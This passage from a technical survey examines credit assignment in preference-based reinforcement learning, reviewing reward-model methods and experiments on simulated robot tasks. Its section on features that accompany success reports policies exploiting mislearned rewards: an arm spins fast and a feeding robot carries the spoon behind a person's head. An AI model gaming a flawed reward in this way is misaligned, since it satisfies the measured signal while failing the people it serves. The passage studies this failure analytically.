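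In *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a standard reward model on 100 or 200 answers about recorded Meta-World behaviour and found that it predicted flat rewards. On a box-closing task, the predicted rewards were almost constant within a segment, while the true rewards varied. On a peg-unplugging task, most predicted rewards were around 0.4 to 0.5 on a normalised scale, whereas more than 40% of the true rewards were below 0.05.

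Gao and colleagues also compared the overall distributions of learned and true rewards on the peg task using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It was 4.46 for the standard model and 0.48 for their own method, which gives more weight to steps that resemble an expert demonstration. By itself, the divergence is weak evidence about credit assignment, because it would still be zero if a model gave the right set of rewards to the wrong steps. The curves within segments are better evidence, though they cover only a few examples.

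The cross-entropy loss keeps pushing the two segments' returns apart even after the preferred segment has the higher return, though the push weakens towards zero without reaching it. Its size is 0.5 when the returns are equal, 0.27 when the preferred segment leads by 1, and about 0.05 when it leads by 3. Their explanation of the flatness needs correcting because they write that the push stops once the preferred segment is ahead.

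The equal gradients explain the flatness better than fading, which can't explain it alone because it weakens the gradient on every step of a pair by the same factor. Fading does affect which pairs correct the model. A pair that the model ranks wrongly by a margin of 1 gets about 15 times the gradient of one that it ranks correctly by 3, so errors in credit mostly get corrected if they lead to wrong rankings. When a flat reward ranks all the answered pairs correctly, little gradient remains to change it.

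Flat rewards don't always prevent learning. With 200 answers, policies trained on the standard model opened a drawer and pulled a lever in about 95% of attempts, though they closed the box in only 2%. Even if all the steps within a segment score alike, steps from good segments can score higher than steps from bad ones. Rewarding the approach as well as the touch may also help the arm find the button. The reward may have contributed little to some of the successes, since Yang and colleagues found that offline training can do well on certain Meta-World tasks with a reward of zero.

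### Features that accompany success

A reward model can also give credit to the wrong feature of a step. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this with three simulated tasks. A two-jointed arm has to reach a target in the first, a robot feeds a person with a spoon in the second, and a robot scratches an itch on a person's arm in the third. The researchers produced trajectories of varying quality by mixing random actions into an expert's behaviour, ranked them by the true reward, and trained a reward model on 52,326 pairs. They then trained policies on the learned reward and on the true one, with three runs each.

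| Task | Correct answers on unseen pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The reward models predicted nearly all the preferences correctly, but the policies still failed. On the reaching task, the learned reward gave an average return of 45.0 to the failing policy and only 3.4 to the policy trained on the true reward. The failing policy was behaving in a way that the learned reward scored highly, so policy training wasn't to blame.

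The arm in the reaching task learned to fold up and spin. Fast joint movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, so the reward model learned a small positive weight on speed. This weight hardly affected its predictions at ordinary speeds, but a policy that spins the arm very fast can get a large reward from it.

In most of the feeding robot's trajectories, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving it towards the back of the head nearly always brought it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness, and the policy carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

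Both mistakes have the same structure as the mug example. Speed and success, or direction and closeness, were correlated in the training pairs, and too few pairs separated them. The held-out pairs came from the same kind of trajectories and had the same correlations, so accuracy on them couldn't reveal the problem. The trained policy then produced the missing combinations, such as a spoon that moves in the usual direction but is far from the mouth.

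Removing irrelevant inputs from the reward model helped in some cases. On the reaching task, performance improved greatly when Tien and colleagues removed the joint angles and speeds, and worsened almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant features they left in. On the feeding task this didn't help, because the model's error was in how it used the spoon's position, which is a necessary input.

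Giving the reward model too little information can be worse. In the feeding task, the success rate was 97% when the reward model's input included everything relevant, but 4% when the food was left out. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so only the reward model needed information about it.

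The experiments also link credit assignment to query ambiguity. Tien and colleagues tried scripted teachers like those in *B-Pref*, including one that skips pairs in which both trajectories are poor. With this teacher, the reward model was at least as accurate on unseen pairs as with a perfect teacher, but the policy did far worse. In *B-Pref*, skipping such pairs had improved results on a four-legged robot. The results may differ because *B-Pref* collects new queries as the policy improves, while Tien and colleagues used a fixed set of pairs. Skipping poor pairs in a fixed set may remove comparisons that show which features of a failure made it bad, and no later query replaces them.

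The fixed set also limits how far the failures generalize to ordinary training. If people had still been answering queries when the arm began to spin, they would presumably have preferred almost any other behavior, and the next refit would have reduced the reward for speed. Tien and colleagues did only a preliminary study of this kind of repeated querying. Their results are a strong reason not to judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out preferences, but they are weaker evidence that learning from preferences fails when people keep answering queries.

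### Short segments or long ones?

The most direct way to narrow down credit is to have people compare shorter segments. A preference between two 100-step trajectories is spread over 200 step rewards, while one between two 5-step segments is spread over 10. If one of the short segments contains the touch, only a few other steps could explain the preference. Cutting up the trajectories also varies which behaviours appear together, because a segment can show the approach without the touch.

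A short segment may leave out the consequences that make an action good or bad. In the version of the button task where a spring pushes the button back up, five steps might show the arm pressing the button but not whether it kept the button down. In Kang and colleagues' example of a car that hits a pedestrian, the driving looks fine if the clip stops before the collision. A person can still guess how the attempt will continue, but their answer then depends on that guess.

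Short segments can also make queries more ambiguous. Suppose one robot earns 0.04 more reward than the other at every step. The returns then differ by 0.2 over 5 steps and by 1 over 25 steps. In the earlier calculation with the rewards $r$ and $-r$, an answer about the shorter pair provides about 0.007 bits and one about the longer pair 0.16 bits, which is 22 times the information for five times the viewing time. But this information is about which behaviour is better overall, and the credit must be divided among more steps in the longer segments.

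If a single event decides the comparison, longer segments have no such advantage. A touch worth 2 makes the same difference to a 5-step segment as to a 25-step one, as long as the segment contains it. The best query is a short clip around the event, but early in training the program can't yet locate the important events.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues accepted the harder credit problem and used long trajectories. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, starts from a hand-written reward that is wrong in places and learns a correction $g$ from preferences:

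$$\hat r(s,a,s')=\hat r_{\text{written}}(s,a,s')+g(s,a,s').$$

Most comparisons were between whole attempts, which lasted 100 steps in the tomato grid, 192 in a pandemic policy simulation and 300 in a motorway traffic simulation. For a simulated diabetes patient, attempts lasted 5,760 steps and were split into three parts to save memory, but one answer could still cover two parts totalling 3,840 steps.

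Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used full trajectories mainly because their experiments relied on scripted answers. Earlier research had found that comparing summed rewards over short segments doesn't reproduce human judgements well. For full trajectories that start and end in the same state, the main competing models of human judgement predict the same answers, at least if the environment contains no randomness, so the simulated answers were more believable. The researchers acknowledge that this choice makes credit assignment harder, and suspect that it caused some of the noise in their results.

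The hand-written reward reduces the difficulty because it already assigns credit to most steps, so the answers only need to correct the rest. When this reward ranks a pair wrongly, the program could either raise the reward of the preferred trajectory or lower that of the rejected one. The method favours lowering, on the assumption that hand-written rewards are usually too high when they are wrong. When the hand-written reward already ranks the pair correctly, the method discourages any change. Both rules are assumptions added to the answers to choose among the corrections that fit them.

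With simulated answers and three runs per method, reward repair matched or outperformed the alternatives in all four environments within the query budgets tested. In three of them, it was also more stable than learning a reward from scratch. In the tomato grid, learning from scratch alternated between better and worse policies as it received more answers, probably because each faulty policy produced the comparisons needed to correct it. Once the agent had looped on one tomato, trajectories with many visits to the same square began to lose comparisons.

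None of the experiments repeats the method with short segments, so they don't show how much worse it does with long trajectories. Whole trajectories seem reasonable for a program that starts with a mostly correct reward, since few steps need new credit. A program that starts from nothing would probably do better with a mixture, using long clips to show whether an attempt worked and short ones around the moments where the long clips differ.

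## How can a trajectory preference be divided among its steps?

A preference between two trajectories is consistent with many ways of dividing credit among their steps, so a method needs further information or assumptions to choose one. Researchers have used assumptions about which rewards are likely, the design of the neural network, a model of how the environment behaves, demonstrations, and edited copies of trajectories. Any of these can be wrong and make the division worse than an even split, so it matters how researchers check the result.

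### Checking where the credit went

A reward model's predictive accuracy is weak evidence that it assigns credit correctly, as the spinning arm and the misdirected spoon showed. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. An agent can take a gamble, which wins one time in ten and otherwise loses, or a safe action with a neutral outcome. The reward model learns from four comparisons. A win beats the safe action in two of them, a win beats a loss in the third, and the safe action beats a loss in the fourth. The gamble wins in three of its five appearances in this data, far more often than its true rate.

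They fitted a standard reward model 500 times. It predicted all four answers correctly every time, but in almost half the runs it gave the gamble itself a higher reward than the safe action. Their own method makes a step's reward depend on what follows it, then averages over the outcomes that occur in a larger set of unlabelled trajectories. This method consistently gave the safe action the higher reward.

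The example shows that learned step rewards can be inaccurate, but the wrong split does no harm in it. Suppose the model gives 1 for gambling, 3 for winning, −3 for losing, and 0 for the safe action and its outcome. The gamble then returns 4 or −2, which averages −1.4, so a trained policy correctly prefers the safe action. Moving the 1 from the gamble to each of its two outcomes would not change these returns. The split would matter if the agent could collect the reward for gambling without then winning or losing. Gao, Fang and colleagues acknowledge that policy training may still find the right action.

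Researchers who have the hidden reward can compare it with the learned one step by step. A common measure is

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_t (r_t-\hat r_t)^2}{\sum_t (r_t-\bar r)^2},$$

where $r_t$ is the true reward, $\hat r_t$ the learned one and $\bar r$ the average true reward. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a model that predicts the average everywhere, and it can be negative. Suppose an attempt has four steps with true rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, the last for pressing the button. A flat reward of 0.25 per step gets an $R^2$ of 0. A reward of 0, 0, 1 and 0, which credits the moment just before the press, gets −1.67. But the flat reward can't distinguish anything within the attempt, while the early one would train a good policy if the press always follows. A high $R^2$ is therefore good evidence, but a low one may only mean that the model divides the credit differently.

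The remaining check is whether a policy trained on the learned reward does the task. People ultimately care about task performance, but it depends on much besides the reward, and on some benchmarks it hardly depends on the reward at all. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), who developed OPRL, examined this dependence in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They found that policies can earn high returns on D4RL even when the rewards are incorrect, according to Gao and colleagues' paper on search-based credit assignment.

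This is probably because offline algorithms avoid actions missing from the dataset. If the recorded behaviour is good, a policy that stays close to it will do well whatever the reward. Gao and colleagues used Meta-World instead, but Yang and colleagues' results with a reward of zero suggest that some Meta-World tasks have the same problem. A success rate is much more informative when compared with that of a policy trained on a deliberately wrong reward, but most of the experiments below lack this control.

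### Assumptions about rewards, and new combinations

Dueling Posterior Sampling, by Novoseller and colleagues, combines an explicit assumption about step rewards with queries that mix steps in new ways. For each compared pair, it puts the differences in step counts described earlier into a list $x_i$, and it estimates the rewards by Bayesian linear regression. With the answers $y_i$ coded as 1 or 0 as before, the estimate is

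$$\hat r=M^{-1}\sum_i\big(y_i-\tfrac12\big)x_i,\qquad M=\lambda I+\sum_i x_ix_i^{\top}.$$

This method fits rewards so that their predicted differences are close to ½ when the first trajectory won and −½ when it lost. The constant $\lambda \geq 1$ penalises large rewards. This penalty is the extra assumption that selects among rewards that fit the answers equally well.

In the mug example with $\lambda=1$, the original answer gives estimates of 0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.1 for smooth carrying, gentle landing, jerky carrying and a bump, splitting the credit evenly as in an ordinary reward model. Suppose the person then prefers smooth carrying with a bump to jerky carrying with a gentle landing. This comparison adds 0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and 0.1, so the new estimates are 0.2, 0, −0.2 and 0, with all the credit going to the carrying.

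The method also measures the uncertainty that remains after each answer. It treats the true rewards as random, with a normal distribution centred on $\hat r$ and covariance $\beta^2M^{-1}$, where $\beta$ is a scaling factor. After the original comparison, the spread is more than twice as large for a comparison of carrying with landing as for the question the person has just answered. An ensemble whose members all split the credit evenly would not show this uncertainty.

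To choose its next query, the algorithm draws two sets of rewards from this distribution, along with two models of how the surroundings respond to actions. It finds the best policy for each draw, runs both policies and asks which trajectory is better. If one draw gives more reward to the carrying and the other to the landing, the two robots are likely to behave differently in a way that helps distinguish these explanations. As the answers accumulate, the draws become more alike and both policies approach the best one.

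Novoseller and colleagues prove a limit on regret, the total amount by which the trajectories fall short of what the best policy would have earned. For $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ steps of experience, the regret grows at a rate of

$$S\sqrt{2AT\log A}$$

in the long run, with high probability. The average shortfall per step therefore shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$. They say this was the first such guarantee for preference-based reinforcement learning. It assumes the following.

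- The numbers of states and actions are finite, and every attempt has the same length.
- A person's satisfaction with a trajectory is the sum of its step rewards.
- The probability of preferring the first trajectory is $\tfrac12+d$, where $d$ is the difference in return.
- The algorithm knows an upper limit on the overall size of the rewards.

The third assumption replaces the Bradley–Terry curve with a straight line. Once the rewards are rescaled, the two agree well for close pairs, because the curve is approximately $\tfrac12+d/4$ near $d=0$. At $d=1$, the line gives 0.75 and the curve gives 0.73. At $d=3$, the line gives 1.25, which isn't a probability, so the guarantee covers only rewards small enough to keep the line's values between 0 and 1.

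The assumption of a finite number of states is a bigger obstacle for robots. Dividing each of the 39 numbers in a Meta-World state into ten ranges would give $10^{39}$ states, and the bound grows in proportion to the number of states. Novoseller and colleagues tested problems with 6, 10 and about 100 states, using simulated answers at several noise levels. Over 100 runs, their algorithm clearly outperformed an earlier preference method and was competitive with a similar algorithm that received the numerical rewards.

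They also replaced the linear regression with Gaussian processes, which usually assume that similar steps earn similar rewards. This often gave the best results, although the proof doesn't cover it. Large problems seem to require an assumption like this, because an agent rarely visits exactly the same state twice and has to transfer credit between similar ones.

### Weights learned from the same answers

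*Preference Transformer* (2023) lets the reward model learn how much each step counts. It replaces the plain sum of rewards with

$$\hat R(\sigma)=\sum_t w_t\,\hat r_t,$$

where $w_t$ is a learned weight and $\hat r_t$ can depend on the steps leading up to $t$. Both come from a transformer, the kind of network used in language models. Its attention layers compute how strongly each step draws on the others. Some of the layers look only backwards in time, while others look in both directions. The paper presents results with real human preferences and claims that the network attends to critical events in the trajectory.

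Weights can keep the fitted rewards from being flat by giving steps different slopes in the loss. The slope for a step in the first segment becomes $w_t(P-y)$ instead of $P-y$, so it is ten times as large for a step with a weight of 0.5 as for one with a weight of 0.05. But the network learns the weights from the same answers that were not enough to determine each step's credit, and the prediction depends only on the product of weight and reward. A weight of 0.1 with a reward of 10 gives the same prediction as a weight of 0.5 with a reward of 2.

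High attention shows which steps the network used to predict the preference, but not necessarily which steps caused the preference. If a robot arm always closes its gripper just before a successful press, a network that attends to the closing gripper predicts preferences as well as one that attends to the press.

The published comparisons give little reason to treat attention weights as an explanation of a preference. On a segment from the box-closing task, Gao and colleagues found that *Preference Transformer* produced more varied rewards than a standard reward model, but its rewards still differed substantially from the true ones. Across eight Meta-World tasks with 200 scripted answers, policies trained with *Preference Transformer* succeeded in 39% of attempts on average, compared with 42% for the standard model. They did much better at sweeping an object into a target area (54% against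 25%) but failed every attempt at a related sweeping task.

With human answers, *Preference Transformer* had a large published lead over a standard reward model, but most of it disappeared when Gao, Fang and colleagues reran both. On four D4RL datasets with a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker, the published scores average 83.7 for *Preference Transformer* and 62.4 for the standard model, while the rerun averages were 80.6 and 77.7. The gap shrank mainly because the standard model improved, especially on one hopper dataset, where its score rose from 11.6 to 64.3. Gao, Fang and colleagues note that details such as how the learned rewards are normalised can have a large effect. The remaining difference is small, and it comes from the benchmark on which Shin and colleagues found that wrong rewards could still give high returns.

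Another approach is multiple-instance learning, in which labels belong to groups of items, called bags, rather than to the individual items, called instances. In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022), Early and colleagues treat a trajectory as a bag and its steps as instances with hidden rewards. Their networks have a memory, so a step's reward can depend on what happened before it.

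The labels in that work are numerical returns, which contain more information than a choice between two trajectories. But even returns can't show how much each step contributed if the steps always occur together.

### Importance for predicting what comes next

Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, take the weights from a world model, here a transformer trained to predict the robot's next state from the preceding states and actions. Training it needs no answers from people, because the robot's stored experience contains the correct predictions. They assume that people judging a trajectory notice the same steps that the world model relies on to predict the future.

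For each segment in a query, the program averages the world model's attention to step $t$ across its layers, which gives an importance $\alpha_t$. It adds up the current reward model's outputs to get the predicted return $\hat G$, and divides this return among the steps in proportion to their importance. The resulting targets enter a second loss,

$$L_{\text{prior}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\hat r_t-\alpha_t\hat G\big)^2,\qquad L=L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda L_{\text{prior}},$$

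where $T$ is the segment's length, $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss and $\lambda$ balances the two.

Suppose the reward model predicts rewards of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6 for three steps, whose importances are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The predicted return is 2, and multiplying it by each importance gives target rewards of 0.4, 1.4 and 0.2. The targets also add up to 2, so the reward model can fit them without changing its prediction of the preference. The preference labels determine how much reward the whole segment should get, and the world model determines how to divide it among the steps.

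Since the importances are never negative, all the targets have the same sign as the return. If the arm presses the button and then knocks over a cup, the targets cannot be positive for the press and negative for the collision. The cross-entropy loss can still help the model learn different rewards for the two events if other comparisons show them separately, but the second loss counteracts this.

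Verma and Metcalf added their method to PEBBLE and tested it on nine simulated tasks with a perfect scripted teacher and five runs per task. The table gives performance averaged over training, as a fraction of the performance of an agent trained on the true reward. Because of the averaging, faster learning also raises the score. MRN, one of the comparison methods, corrects the reward model using the performance of the value network.

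| Task | Hindsight PRIOR | PEBBLE | Best of SURF, RUNE and MRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a window | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Open a door | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Open a drawer | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Sweep into a target | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Press a button | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Unlock a door | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Walker, walk | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Cheetah, run | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Four-legged robot, walk | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

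Hindsight PRIOR has the best score on all six Meta-World tasks, though its lead is small on the button task. SURF scored higher on the walker task, although Verma and Metcalf write that Hindsight PRIOR matches or exceeds the other methods on every task. On the window task, Hindsight PRIOR with 20% wrong answers did better than PEBBLE did with none.

One version gave every step the same importance, to test whether any redistribution would have helped. It did about as well as PEBBLE, or slightly better on some tasks, so the choice of weights seems to matter. Another version was meant to exaggerate the differences in importance and performed about the same as the original. But its formula limits the most important step to about 2.7 times the weight of the least important, so it may sometimes have reduced the differences instead.

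The assumption that links prediction to preference is the weakest part. The world model's importance weights don't depend on what the person wants, so a trajectory gets the same weights whether the person wants the button pressed or wants the arm to stay away from it. When a robot carries coffee, the moment it turns towards the table may be the best clue to where the mug goes next. A few spilled drops hardly affect the robot's later positions, but they could easily decide which of two trajectories a person prefers. The turn would then get the credit or blame that the spill should get.

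Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that people may consider different states important. As a qualitative check, they looked at a jump in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the world model attended to the point from which the character leaps. That is a sensible step to emphasize, but the example doesn't test a case where the player's aim differs from what happens in the game.

They also made $\lambda$ so large that the reward model learned almost entirely from $L_{\text{prior}}$, and the model failed to learn anything useful. They conclude that importance alone isn't enough to define the task. That is surely right, but the test could hardly have turned out otherwise, because a reward of zero for every step makes the predicted return zero, so every target is zero and the loss is zero.

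### Closeness to a demonstration

A demonstration does depend on the task. *Search-Based Preference Weighting*, the method that Gao and colleagues propose, compares each step in a query with a recorded expert. It finds the expert's most similar state and action and calls the distance to it $d_t$. The weight of the step is

$$w_t=\frac{\exp(-d_t/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{H}\exp(-d_k/\tau)},$$

where $H$ is the length of the segment and the temperature $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are. This formula is called a softmax. The weights add up to 1, and the Bradley–Terry model then compares the weighted sums $\sum_t w_t\hat r_t$ of the two segments.

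For example, the arm might drift, approach the button and touch it in a three-step segment, at distances of 1.4, 0.7 and 0 from the nearest expert step. With $\tau=0.7$, the exponentials are 0.14, 0.37 and 1, and dividing by their sum gives weights of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The touch gets more than seven times as much of each correction as the drift. A very large $\tau$ would weight the steps almost equally, and a very small one would put nearly all the weight on the touch. Gao and colleagues tried five settings and got the best results with 0.7.

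A step's weight measures how close it is to the expert compared with the rest of its segment. Distances of 6.4, 5.7 and 5.0 would give the same weights, even though the arm would be far from anything the expert did. The weights also don't depend on which segment won. If an arm approaches well but then misses, and its segment loses, the good approach gets the largest share of the blame. Other queries in which a good approach wins have to offset this.

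Gao and colleagues tested the method with one expert demonstration, recorded behaviour from Meta-World, and a scripted teacher. The table compares its success rate with that of the best of five methods that learn from preferences alone, usually LiRE. Success rates are in per cent, with standard deviations over five runs.

| Task | Search-based, 100 answers | Best other, 100 | Search-based, 200 answers | Best other, 200 |
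|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplug a peg | 45.2 ± 15.4 | 34.8 ± 23.2 | 63.2 ± 14.6 | 39.6 ± 22.9 |
| Close a box | 46.8 ± 14.9 | 16.8 ± 20.5 | 41.2 ± 15.5 | 25.6 ± 17.5 |
| Sweep | 50.0 ± 16.5 | 46.4 ± 13.8 | 74.8 ± 11.6 | 52.8 ± 11.7 |
| Sweep into a target | 57.6 ± 12.6 | 54.8 ± 13.2 | 64.4 ± 16.5 | 56.0 ± 7.5 |
| Pull a handle sideways | 53.2 ± 10.8 | 61.2 ± 5.2 | 59.0 ± 6.0 | 65.4 ± 5.2 |
| Turn a dial | 46.4 ± 6.4 | 44.8 ± 13.0 | 48.4 ± 5.9 | 50.4 ± 11.3 |
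| Open a drawer | 99.2 ± 1.2 | 92.4 ± 8.1 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 94.8 ± 6.6 |
| Pull a lever | 98.4 ± 1.5 | 98.8 ± 12.5 | 98.4 ± 2.6 | 95.8 ± 11.8 |

The search-based method leads on six of the eight tasks at each budget. With 100 answers, it trails LiRE on the handle and, marginally, OPRL on the lever. With 200, it trails LiRE on the handle and the dial. Many of its leads are small compared with the spread between runs. With 100 answers, only the lead on closing the box looks large. With 200, the leads on unplugging the peg and sweeping also look large. The drawer and lever results provide little evidence about credit assignment, because flat rewards are already enough for those tasks.

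The other methods in the table had no demonstration, so part of the gain may come from the expert's behaviour rather than better credit assignment. Gao and colleagues therefore compared their search-based method with three other ways of combining a demonstration with preferences, and it did better on most tasks. They also tried using the demonstration without preferences. Imitating it rarely worked except on the drawer task, and rewarding the agent for staying close to it failed on most tasks. But on the sweeping task that reward reached 54.4%, more than the search-based method achieved with the same demonstration and 100 answers.

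Gao and colleagues used the same demonstration-based weights in a weighted sum and in Verma and Metcalf's redistribution loss, and compared the two on three tasks. With 200 answers, the weighted sum succeeded in 74.8% of attempts at sweeping, 59.0% at the handle and 48.4% at the dial, compared with 36.8%, 32.8% and 38.4% for redistribution. They suggest that the redistribution loss conflicts with the preference loss. That is plausible, but the size of the conflict depends on $\lambda$, which Verma and Metcalf set to 1,000 on Meta-World and 5 on the walking and running tasks.

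With 200 answers from experienced human annotators, the search-based method closed the box in 56.4% of attempts and swept the object into the target in 70.0%. *Preference Transformer* reached 19.2% and 39.2% on the same tasks. The search-based method did better on both tasks than it had with the scripted teacher, but the annotators compared segments from policies of different skill levels, so their pairs may have been easier to judge than the random pairs in the main experiment.

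How well this works depends on the demonstration. If the expert presses the button from above, a press from the side may be far from every recorded step and get little weight, even if people like it just as much. A few varied demonstrations would reduce this problem. The distances also depend on the units of the measurements, as with state entropy, and varied demonstrations would not reduce that dependence.

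### Changing a few steps

Weighting steps only reinterprets existing trajectories. PRIMT, by Wang and colleagues, also creates new ones. After each clear preference, it copies the preferred trajectory and changes a few steps. If a copy is worse than the original, the changed steps must be the reason.

1. A language model looks at the preferred trajectory and lists the steps that it thinks explain the preference.
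2. It makes a small change at one of them that should make the trajectory worse. In one example the robot hesitates before grasping a cube, and in another it holds the cube too long before letting go. The model may smooth two or three steps on either side. A program discards copies that differ too much from the original.
3. The language model compares the copy with the original, and the program keeps the copy only if the model judges it worse.

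Each preferred trajectory can have up to five of these counterfactual copies. Let $r_t^*$ and $r_t^{\text{cf}}$ be the learned rewards for step $t$ in the original and the copy, and let $H_t$ be 1 for an edited step and 0 for any other. The auxiliary loss is

$$L_{\text{aux}}=\sum_t H_t\log\!\big(1+e^{\,r_t^{\text{cf}}-r_t^*}\big)+\sum_t(1-H_t)\big(r_t^*-r_t^{\text{cf}}\big)^2.$$

The first sum pushes the rewards apart at the edited steps, and the second pulls them together everywhere else. Suppose the three steps have rewards of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 in the original and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 in the copy, and only the second step was edited. The first sum is 0.60 and falls as the gap at the second step widens, while the second sum is 0.04 and falls as the gap at the third step closes. The program multiplies this loss by a constant and adds it to the usual preference loss.

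If the copy were identical outside a single edited step, the auxiliary loss would add nothing. The reward model gives identical steps identical rewards, so they cancel in the Bradley–Terry formula, and the usual loss already equals the first sum. The auxiliary loss matters when the smoothing changes neighbouring steps or the edit covers several steps. When the edit covers several, a large reward gap at any one of them is enough to make the usual loss low, whereas the auxiliary loss is low only if there is a gap at all of them. The auxiliary loss therefore spreads the blame evenly again, though over far fewer steps.

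Wang and colleagues tested these components by removing them on two tasks, opening a door and picking up an object. Final performance dropped significantly without the edited copies, and it also dropped when they kept the copies but left out the auxiliary loss. They also used $R^2$ to measure how well the learned rewards matched the true ones. The table shows five of their tasks.

| Task | Full PRIMT | Without the auxiliary loss | Without edited copies |
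|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Pick up an object | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| Stack a cube | 0.78 | −1.31 | −2.28 |
| Press a button | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Open a door | 0.64 | −1.19 | 0.15 |

Full PRIMT is well ahead on all five, which is the most direct evidence for better credit assignment in any of these papers. Together with the drop in final performance, this is fairly strong evidence that the edits and the loss work as a pair. On the door and the object, using the copies without the auxiliary loss gave a worse match than using no copies. Adding near-identical pairs to the data can apparently make the learned reward worse if the training signal doesn't indicate where they differ.

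The claim that the edited copy is worse requires the most trust. A language model chooses the step to edit, makes the edit and then checks it, so the same error can pass through all three stages. If the model treats hesitation as always bad, it will insert a pause, label the paused version worse and train the reward model to penalise pausing. Somebody who wants a robot to be careful around glassware might prefer the pause. PRIMT's ordinary queries also go to a model that processes images, but only the language model checks the edits, and it can miss visible mistakes because it reads coordinates. The language model's judgments apparently match the hidden reward well enough on the benchmark tasks, but they are less likely to match preferences that the task description leaves out.

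A person could check the edits instead, and the program could learn a lot about credit from a pair that differs in one known place. But the method keeps its edits small, and two clips that differ by a brief pause are close to the kind of pair people find hardest to judge. Showing only the few seconds around the edit, or pointing out what changed, might let people judge the pair without a larger edit.

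## Do people judge a trajectory by the sum of its rewards?

Suppose one clip shows a robot hand 30, 20 and then 10 cm from a button, and another shows it 10, 20 and then 30 cm away. If the reward for each step is minus the distance, both clips have a return of −60, so a Bradley–Terry model that sums rewards predicts that people pick each clip half the time. Most people would surely pick the one where the hand is approaching the button. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) uses a pair like this, with equal average distances to the goal, to argue that people consider more than summed reward. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar case in which only reaching the goal earns a reward. Any two clips that stop short of the goal then have a return of zero, even if the hand was moving towards it in one and away from it in the other.

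Summed reward can also rank the wrong clip higher. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one car speeds towards a brick wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other clip, a car avoids a crash but scrapes the wall. The second car loses some reward for the scrape, so the first, which has lost none yet, has the higher return.

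### Better decisions instead of higher rewards

Knox and colleagues propose that people compare the quality of the decisions in each segment. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest return an agent can expect from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the return it can expect if it takes action $a$ first and acts in the best possible way afterwards. The advantage of the action under the optimal policy is

$$A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s),$$

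which is zero for a best action and negative for any other. The regret of a segment is $-\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t)$, the total expected return that its decisions gave away. People tend to prefer the segment with less regret:

$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-\big[\sum_t A^*(s^1_t,a^1_t)-\sum_t A^*(s^2_t,a^2_t)\big]\big)}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with advantages in place of rewards. Assmus and colleagues print it with a minus sign in front of each advantage, which would mean people favour the worse decisions.

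If actions have predictable results, then $Q^*(s_t,a_t)=r_t+V^*(s_{t+1})$, and the values in the middle of the segment cancel:

$$\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t)=\sum_t r_t+V^*(s_{\text{end}})-V^*(s_{\text{start}}).$$

A person who follows this model counts both the rewards and how much the agent's prospects improved during the clip. For example, suppose every step gives a reward of −1 until the hand reaches the button, and both hands start five steps away. The first hand takes two steps towards the button, which gives $-2+(-3)-(-5)=0$. The second takes two steps away from it, which gives $-2+(-7)-(-5)=-4$. Both returns are −2, but the regret model gives a 0.98 probability that a person prefers the first clip. The two models agree when both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the attempt, so the choice between them matters mainly for short clips.

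The two models also differ on luck. Buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision under $Q^*$, which averages over all possible draws, so the regret model assumes that people would disapprove of the purchase even if the ticket wins. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and the interface.

The choice of preference model affects how many early queries are ambiguous. In the task where every step costs 1, any two unfinished clips of equal length have the same return, so a judge who sums rewards can only guess. Under the regret model, replacing one step away from the button with a step towards it gives a clip a 0.88 probability of being preferred to the original. Clips of aimless twitching remain hard to rank, but a slight drift towards the button makes them easier to rank. The models can also disagree, as on the pair from Tu and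 colleagues in which one hand was closer to the button and the other was approaching it. A judge who adds up closeness picks the first, while one who looks at the decisions picks the second, as the language model did.

### A study with a delivery van

Knox and colleagues tested both models on people's answers about a simple delivery game. A van moves one square at a time on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earns 50, hitting a sheep costs 50, and either one ends the attempt. Each move costs 1, or 2 on brick, and some squares have a coin worth 1 or a roadblock that costs 1. Participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk learned these rewards as sums of money and practised driving the van. They then answered 40 to 50 queries, each comparing two three-step segments, by choosing left, right, "same" or "can't tell".

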